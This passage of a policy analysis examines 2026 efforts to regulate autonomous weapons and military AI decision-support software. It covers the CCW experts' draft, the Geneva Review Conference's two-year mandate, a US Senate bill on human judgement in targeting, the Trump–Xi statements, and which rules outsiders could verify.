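The experts also left two firmer rules out of the July draft. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank remains military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be civilian again by the afternoon. The ICRC was still calling for the ban after the talks ended.

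The text's definition is stricter than the Pentagon's in one respect. The chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can find and attack targets alone would meet the definition even if its maker says that an operator must always decide. The Pentagon directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons gives more weight to what developers intend.

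Decision-support systems fall outside the definition because they do not attack anything. Using one with a weapon might take that weapon outside the definition too. The chair distinguished a weapon sent against a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that personnel have identified, from one that selects its own targets within a category. If software found the formation and an officer accepted it after a glance, a government could argue that personnel had identified it. Critics would have a good answer, since the chair's wording is that personnel must "have themselves determined" the group, but nobody has settled how much thought that requires.

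Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways to deal with decision-support software: add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or adopt no special approach. They think the facts could justify any of these and that the choice depends on what governments are willing to support. A separate process looks more promising than adding it to the existing talks. Negotiators there took more than ten years to agree on a description of autonomous weapons, and adding software that dozens of armies already use would give reluctant governments another reason to delay.

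### The November conference and its two-year mandate

The experts sent their text to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Campaigners wanted the conference to start negotiating a binding protocol with a one-year deadline, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Early in the week, a clear majority backed a milder proposal to negotiate one by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Friday, delegates behind closed doors were discussing a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. This became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30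 a.m. they were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028. In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Le Poidevin had reported in September that India and Türkiye, like the United States, preferred something closer to guidelines. A News reports that in October 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That vote is weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because an instrument need not be binding.

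Opponents argue that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Some of these weapons may prove to reduce harm, but letting each state choose its own controls would also leave it to judge whether they were adequate, which would make an international rule almost pointless.

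Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. But the next two years of talks will follow the same consensus rule, so the same governments can block an agreement. The alternative is to negotiate elsewhere, perhaps through the General Assembly. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines left this convention's talks in the 1990s and got their treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably lack the countries whose weapons matter most, though it could still influence what their allies buy and permit.

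### Bills in Congress

The US Senate's draft of this year's defence bill could reach further than the UN text, because it covers planning as well as weapons. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would apply to decision-support software such as Maven. The bill would also write into law some of Directive 3000.09's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

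The bill's main weakness is that it does not specify what the human judgement must involve. The Pentagon could interpret "appropriate" as loosely in the statute as it does in its own directive. An officer who approves a list of fifty targets in ten minutes has arguably exercised some judgement. Still, a statute would bind the Pentagon even if it rewrote the directive.

None of this was law as of mid-November, because the House and Senate had not yet agreed on and passed a final version. If they do not do so before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

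### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (2026).

Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader phrase that does not mention military decisions. The three versions are compatible, but they do not amount to a commitment that either side could hold the other to. Even Bessent's version would require only that a person be involved, and a commander could meet that requirement by approving a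 machine's list.

By contrast, the two countries put their 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons in writing. After an earlier summit in September 2026, the United States took a more practical step by announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, 2026). If a drone attacked the wrong ship, one government could use such a channel to quickly tell the other that it had not ordered the attack.

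### Which rules anyone could check

Two officers could each look at the same two satellite pictures, one older and one recent, and approve a strike after four minutes. One might compare the pictures carefully while the other thinks about something else. The log would show the same files, time spent and approval for both.

| Rule | What an outsider might establish | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
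| Legal review of weapons | Whether a review procedure exists | Whether the tests were any good |
| Limits on area, time and number of attacks | Where and when a weapon struck | The limits the commander had set |
| Proposed ban on targeting people | Whether a captured weapon can recognise people | What a later update would change |
| Control and human judgement | Whether a weapon has a data link | Whether anyone used it to judge |
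| The Senate bill's planning clause | Incidents and test results, if Congress publishes them | How carefully officers considered ordinary targets |
| The Trump–Xi understanding | Almost nothing | What either side thinks it agreed to |

The lack of a data link on a drone is good evidence that nobody could have vetoed its final dive, but finding a link does not show that a person made the decision, or made it well. Foreign inspectors would need the targeting logs to learn more, and no government at war will hand those to a rival. Türkiye even stated in September that the experts' text could not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

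The two rules that the ICRC proposed are therefore better for an international agreement than any of the three formulas. Inspectors could search a captured weapon for software that recognises people, and investigators could check what a weapon hit against a list of permitted objects. Both methods are imperfect, since an army can change the software overnight and a missile can hit a bus by accident. But repeated strikes of this kind would be evidence of a violation, while outsiders would be unable to see whether people were routinely approving strikes quickly.

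Governments can check their own forces much more thoroughly. An inspector general can read the logs, interview the officers and plant false targets to see who objects. The Senate's clause would be far stronger if Congress also required such tests at wartime pace, with a yearly report on how many false targets the reviewers caught. Some of the figures might have to be secret, but the armed services committees could see them, and a command that caught three false targets in fifty would have to explain what judgement its reviewers had exercised.
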